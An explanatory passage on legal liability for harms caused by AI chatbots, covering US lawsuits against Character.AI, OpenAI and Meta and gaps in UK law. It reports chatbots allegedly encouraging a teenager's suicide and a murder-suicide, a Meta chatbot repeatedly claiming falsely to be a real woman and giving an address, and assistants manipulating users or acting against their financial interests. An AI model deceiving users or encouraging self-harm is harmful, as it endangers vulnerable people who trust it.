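*Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes a Florida lawsuit against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI by a mother who alleged that a companion chatbot had encouraged the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

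Similar suits against the same companies followed in other states, including New York, Texas and Colorado. OpenAI and Microsoft also faced a Californian lawsuit, still undecided in early 2026, which claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged a Connecticut man with a mental illness to kill his mother and himself.

Under a traditional test in American product liability law, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is close to the average-consumer standard. Under another test, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and the available alternatives, so claimants can more easily rely on evidence about vulnerable users.

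The choice of test could matter in a case like that of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. Browning recounts that a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. Most adults might not have believed the chatbot, but a company with millions of users can expect some of them to have cognitive impairments. A claimant would also have to connect the chatbot's false claim to the fall, which is harder than showing he believed it.

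### Gaps in UK law

British users may find it difficult to get any redress. In Tech Policy Press, Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute summarises a legal analysis that the institute published with the law firm AWO in late 2025. The analysis found significant gaps in the law in all four scenarios it considered. In one, a wellbeing assistant misses signs that a user's mental health is getting worse. In another, a personal assistant makes purchases and investments that are not in the user's best financial interests.

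Stronger rules often apply only above a threshold. A chatbot counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so one sold as "emotional support" probably avoids the medical device rules. Data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of how the assistant operated in their case. In many claims, the user must also prove that the developer fell below the required standard of care, which is poorly defined for such new systems. Published manipulation evaluations could help define it, since they show what a careful developer can check.

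Public enforcement is stronger because, since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority can decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. This power is better suited to the case of the lender's midnight messages than to that of an AI companion that leaves someone isolated without selling them anything.

Smakman also warns that relying heavily on an assistant may weaken a user's claim, because the law can expect people to have taken opportunities to limit their losses. In a claim for undue influence, the same reliance helps the user, because it is part of what they have to prove.
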